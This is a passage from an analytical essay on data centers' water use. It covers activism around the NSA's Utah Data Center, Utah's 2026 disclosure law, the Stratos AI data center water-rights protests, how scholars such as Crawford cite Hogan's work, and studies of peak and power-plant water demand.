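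The campaigns mostly used water to oppose surveillance rather than to protect the environment, which fits Hogan's word "tool" quite literally. They give less support to the hope that water may change how the public thinks about Big Data, since the people who testified for the bill already opposed the NSA's collection of data. Hogan's remark in the interview about "powerful action and intervention" fits the records case but not the campaign to cut off the supply, since the center lost no water as a result.

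NSA officials also responded to the underlying complaint, maintaining that the center protected national security networks and that its operations complied with US law. Neither the records committee nor the legislature could determine whether this was true.

### Utah in 2026

Utah has since passed a law requiring large new data centers to disclose some of the information Carlisle requested. Governor Spencer Cox signed HB 76, the *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments*, in March 2026. Operators must tell their water supplier and the state how much water they expect to use at least 90 days before construction, and then report actual withdrawals every year. A company can ask the state to keep some details confidential, such as its conservation efforts, but the state must publish the amount of water withdrawn at each site, the kind of figure Bluffdale once withheld on security grounds.

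The law applies only to centers that begin operating on or after July 1, 2026, so the NSA's center is exempt even though it uses far more water than the 75 acre-foot threshold. The penalty for refusing to report is also small, at up to $100 a day. A full year of fines at the maximum rate would about equal the NSA center's average monthly water bill in 2014.

The largest current fight is over the Stratos project, an AI data center complex that investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build in the Hansel Valley, north of the Great Salt Lake. By the December 1 deadline, opponents had filed more than 900 formal protests, at $15 each, against its application for water rights, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). Earthjustice, a law firm representing environmental groups, objects that the project would turn a seasonal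 farm right into a year-round industrial supply and consume about 987 acre-feet a year. That is around two and a half times what the NSA's center takes. A canal company fears for its own water rights, and the state's wildlife division filed a protest too.

Paul Palandjian, chief executive of the developer, O'Leary Digital, disputes the premise. He said in KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* that the company had capped its water use below what the land consumes now and that a pipeline would carry unused water closer to the lake.

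Surveillance is almost absent from this dispute. Martin (2026) reported in *Community unites over concerns about proposed Box Elder data center* that organizers who led a tour of the valley in July highlighted the lake, wildlife habitat and nearby communities. In The Intercept's *The Race to Build AI Data Centers*, a critic from Food and Water Watch objects to the project's demands for water, energy and gas, while O'Leary presents the project as part of a race with China. The commentator Heidi Hart mentions the complex's "additional function as a surveillance machine", but only after water and power, and quotes no protester who raised it.

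The procedure may explain some of this silence. Teresa Wilhelmsen, the state engineer, told FOX 13 that the law limits her mainly to considering the water itself, the project's feasibility and harm to the public welfare, so objectors have good reason to write about the lake. They also have a formal way to object that OffNow lacked, because Stratos needs its own water right, while the NSA buys water from a city that already had it to sell. Hart credits an earlier round of nearly 700 protests with the withdrawal of two Stratos applications. Wilhelmsen's decision on the current application could take up to 18 months, and either side can then go to court.

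## Citations and the debate over AI's water use

Hogan wrote about a surveillance archive several years before AI became the main driver of data center growth. Scholars who write about AI and cloud computing still cite the article, though usually for a single point and sometimes only in a list of citations.

### How scholars cite the article

In *Data sinks, carbon services*, Bresnihan and Brodie (2023) cite a 2015 work by Hogan, most likely the Utah article, once, in a list of writing on data centers' "externalities", or harms that fall on other people. They examine plans to put data centers and wind farms on Ireland's peat bogs. Bord na Móna, the semi-state company that dug peat there for decades, owns about 80,000 hectares and now calls itself a "climate solutions" company. Bresnihan and Brodie argue that the Irish state sees the bogs much as British colonial planners did, as wasteland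 that must be made profitable.

Bresnihan and Brodie's argument doesn't depend on Utah, but their Irish case is a useful test of how widely Hogan's approach applies. Ireland's climate suits cooling, and the dispute there is over electricity. The grid operator projected that data centers would use a quarter of the country's energy by 2030, and strain on the grid led to warnings of blackouts in the winter of 2021–22. Hogan's general claim that a data center depends on what its surroundings can supply holds in Ireland too, but water matters much less. Bresnihan and Brodie also study policies and investments across a region instead of one building, so they avoid generalizing from a single site.

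Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues (2025) list Hogan's article among the 164 references in *The nature of AI*. They are mostly geographers and study AI in cities, from self-driving cars to automated traffic management. They warn that cooling data centers adds stress to strained aquifers, and they repeat an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took about 700,000 liters of fresh water on site (roughly 185,000 gallons, or half a day's supply for the Utah Data Center). While Hogan wrote about the water used for surveillance, they also worry that smart water meters will let companies and governments monitor households.

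Other scholars were also writing about the physical side of the internet. A reading list called *Critical Data Center Studies* includes three books from 2015, among them Nicole Starosielski's *The Undersea Network*. In *The making of critical data center studies* (2025), Edwards, Cooper and Hogan describe how this research became a field in which scholars from the humanities and social sciences study the politics, labor and environmental effects of data centers. They say the field has moved from asking whether people can see the infrastructure to asking about efficiency, policy, popular culture and "planetary devastation". Hogan's 2015 article fits both stages, since it uses water to make a secretive building visible and then discusses what the public could do about it. Because Hogan co-wrote this history, it is weak evidence of the article's influence.

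Legal writing also cites work from this field. Curtin's *Data Center Resource Consumption, Policy Priorities, and Regulatory Intervention* opens with a quotation from Brodie on whether data infrastructure will benefit local people equitably.

None of these writers argues with Hogan. Pasek comes closer to direct criticism by objecting that cloud companies treat their data centers as interchangeable.

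### *Atlas of AI*

The article's clearest link to writing on AI is Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), a widely read book about the minerals, energy, labor and data that go into AI systems. Its first chapter begins at a lithium mine in Nevada, then covers rare earth processing in Inner Mongolia and tin mining in Indonesia before turning to data centers. Crawford then spends about a page on water, with the Utah Data Center in Bluffdale as her only example. She could not visit it, so she looked at it from a cul-de-sac on a nearby hill.

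Crawford cites Hogan for one sentence, that the struggle over water began before the center officially opened because of its location in "drought-parched Utah". She relies on other sources for the activists' campaign and Bluffdale's contract. But her reasoning resembles Hogan's well beyond that sentence. Like Hogan, she connects the urge to collect data with a disregard for natural limits. She calls this "extractivism" and argues that mining people for data encourages the older kind of mining. She also quotes Coole and Frost's *New Materialisms* in a note to the same chapter, so the resemblance may come from shared reading as much as from Hogan's article.

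The subject shifts from surveillance to the costs of AI. Crawford presents the center as one of the largest in the country, and AI depends on large data centers, but she does not say that the NSA trains AI models in Bluffdale. The center is a fair illustration, but it reveals little about how much water AI uses.

Crawford handles the numbers less well. She writes that local journalists wanted to confirm an estimate of 1.7 million gallons a day and that the NSA "initially refused to share usage data". This accurately describes how the dispute began, but the bills that Bluffdale released in 2014, seven years before her book was published, showed metered use of about an eighth of the estimate. The passage omits that figure, so readers see only the forecast.

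Crawford writes that Bluffdale sold the water at rates well below average. She also omits the minimum payment that made it more expensive in the early years. She concludes that water for cooling servers "is being taken away from communities and habitats". Any large user in a dry valley takes some water that others could have used, but the center accounts for around 0.4 percent of its water district's demand, and her wording suggests a much larger loss than the records support.

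### Peak demand on public water systems

Engineers and computer scientists have meanwhile produced much better measurements of data centers' water use, for reasons unrelated to Hogan's article. To estimate how much water US data centers will take from public water systems by 2030, Han and colleagues started with the 2024 sustainability reports of twelve companies. Five are hyperscale operators, large technology companies that run their own very large data centers, and seven are colocation companies, which rent space to others. Together they account for about 86 percent of the country's hyperscale computing load and 22 percent of its colocation load.

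The researchers used these reports to calculate how much water the industry uses per unit of computing energy, then applied that rate to projections of growth. Their baseline keeps the rate at its 2024 level, while two other scenarios lower it by 5 or 10 percent a year. In the baseline, data centers would withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, or 0.6 to 1.1 percent of all withdrawals by public water systems. Their share of consumption would be higher, at 4 to 7 percent, because they evaporate most of the water they withdraw. These figures could fall by half in the most optimistic scenario.

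Han and colleagues call the annual totals "relatively modest" and are more worried about the hottest days. A data center's highest daily use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. A utility has to build enough treatment plants, pumps and pipes to meet that peak, even if they are partly idle for the rest of the year. In the baseline scenario, data centers would need between 697 million and 1.45 billion gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about a billion. In the optimistic scenario, they would need between 227 and 604 million.

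Few towns have much water capacity to spare. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average water system could treat only 720,000 gallons a day more than its customers used at their peak. By the researchers' estimate, a data center with 100 megawatts of computing load and evaporative cooling generally needs an allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and more in a hot climate. When a developer requested six million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". A data center in Indiana may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when it is due to receive its full eight million gallons a day. The center will rely on evaporative cooling on the hottest days, although its owner advertises a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water.

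The peak figures are the weakest part of the study, because operators rarely disclose them. Han and colleagues had to rely on utility data, government records and planning documents, and the 1.7 million gallons once forecast for Bluffdale was also a planning figure. If developers ask for more water than they end up using, the projected peaks will be too high. The researchers say they chose conservative values. Even when nobody draws on an allocation, the utility cannot promise the same capacity to a new factory or housing estate.

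On-site water consumption depends heavily on design. In the twelve companies' reports, it ranges from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, a more than twentyfold difference.

### Water used to generate electricity

Guidi and Dominici's finding that data centers use most of their water through their power supply seems to hold in Arizona too. In *Arizona data centers drive up water demand*, Hager (2026) reported in October that AI data centers around Phoenix use relatively little water on site but a lot of electricity, which takes a lot of water to generate. The report shows the Redhawk plant, a gas-fired station west of the city that its owner plans to expand as demand for power rises. Hager made the same point on national radio a month later in *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them* (2026).

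Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental risks, estimated that power plants' water use in Arizona could quadruple to meet demand from data centers, reaching 14.5 billion gallons a year, according to Grist. That would supply at least 50,000 homes. Many of these plants are in rural areas and may depend on groundwater.

*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers worldwide consumed about 148 billion gallons of water in 2023. Two thirds went to generating electricity, a quarter to cooling on site, and the rest to making hardware. Of the eleven large technology companies in the study, only Meta reports the water consumed in generating its electricity, which is about 23 times what the company consumes directly.

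De Vries-Gao also estimates that AI alone could have consumed between 83 and 202 billion gallons of water in 2025. The range is wide because no company reports how much of its electricity or water goes to AI. Even the lower figure assumes about a gallon for every kilowatt-hour of electricity, close to what Meta reports for its own supply. The International Energy Agency's figures for all data centers imply about a third of a gallon, which would make the estimate for AI roughly two thirds lower. De Vries-Gao notes that power plants can use from less than a liter to thousands of liters per kilowatt-hour, depending on technology and location, so a global average is a poor guide to any one data center.

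A company's choice of cooling also affects this amount. In Nevada, Han and colleagues found that a data center with mostly non-evaporative cooling needed 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same computing than one the same company cools largely by evaporation. Dry cooling can therefore reduce the water use a company reports while increasing the water that power plants use elsewhere.

The larger amount is not always the larger problem. Han and colleagues point out that power plants mostly use water that is unfit to drink, so they seldom compete with households for treated supply. A town may be short of treatment capacity while the aquifer beneath a distant power plant is falling, and adding the two volumes together hides both problems.

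### Is the concern exaggerated?

Skeptics can make a strong case with figures from the most concerned researchers. According to Han and colleagues, power plants account for 42.5 percent of water withdrawals in the contiguous United States and crop irrigation for another 43 percent. That leaves at most 14.5 percent for public water systems. If data centers take about 1 percent of public supply in 2030, their direct withdrawals would be less than 0.2 percent of the national total.

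Large numbers are easy to quote without this context. Snopes' *Will Utah data center use 16B gallons of water* (2026) compared the figure in its title with the roughly 847 billion gallons that Utahns use as a whole. Sixteen billion gallons would be about 2 percent of the state's use, but more than 120 times what the NSA's center takes. Arizona faces deep cuts to its supply from the Colorado River, but researchers told Tucson Weekly for *'No Extra Water'* (2026) that data centers are not responsible for the shortage, at least for now. The Morrison Institute's *From Copper, Cattle and Cotton to Chips and Cloud Computing* (2026) compares data centers with central Arizona's other large water users outside farming, such as power plants, chip factories and turf facilities, in part to correct misconceptions about high-tech water demand.

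Some of the numbers are also probably wrong. Writers kept citing the Utah forecast after meter readings had contradicted it, and estimates of AI's water use change severalfold with one assumption about power plants. Totals also depend on what researchers count. Hardware manufacturing makes up 8 percent of the International Energy Agency's estimate, but Han and colleagues cite a study in which the supply chain accounts for over 99 percent of one technology company's water footprint. Newer equipment may reduce water use, since liquid-cooled AI servers can run at higher temperatures than ordinary ones and outside air can therefore cool them for more of the year.

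The best reply to arguments based on national totals is that data centers draw on local water supplies. The Center for Water Policy, whose researchers wrote the law article *Powering Progress or Peril?*, says some data centers use as much as a quarter of the local supply. In California, more than half of urban water suppliers report no surplus capacity over the year. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) makes a similar point about the environment, and proposes that operators judge water by its value as well as its volume, since its value depends on where and when they consume it. Evaporating a gallon in a wet spring harms a river much less than evaporating a gallon in an August drought, whether at a power plant or a cooling tower.

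Local stories need checking as much as national totals do. Curtin describes Beverly Morris, a retired woman outside Atlanta who flushes her toilet with a bucket because the water pressure is too low. Her pipes worked when she bought the house in 2016. Her story shows how a household can be affected, but establishing what caused the damage requires inspecting the pipes and the local water system.

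The argument about local and peak limits holds despite the skeptics' case, because a town can run short of water on the hottest day of the year even if AI's share of national water use is small. A problem of local and peak capacity is also narrower and, in many places, easier to solve. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at around $10 billion in most scenarios and at most $58 billion, which is modest compared with what the AI industry invests, and one company has committed up to $400 million to water systems near its planned data centers in Louisiana. Money helps less where the water source itself is limited. According to county records in Virginia, expanding one project's supply from two to eight million gallons a day "will limit the water supply available" to the rest of the area until the authority finds new sources, and developing a new source can take 20 years.

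Communities often have to make these decisions with little information. Hager found that Arizona's utilities do not have to report much about the water they use to generate power, and the researchers in Tucson Weekly could not say exactly how much each data center uses. Pinheiro Privette, who researches AI's water use, told KUNR (2026) that better disclosure would help communities weigh economic development against their long-term water supply. Han and colleagues want operators to report their peak daily use as well as their annual totals. Utah's new reporting law covers annual withdrawals, but a town cannot tell from a yearly total how much water a data center will need on the hottest day.
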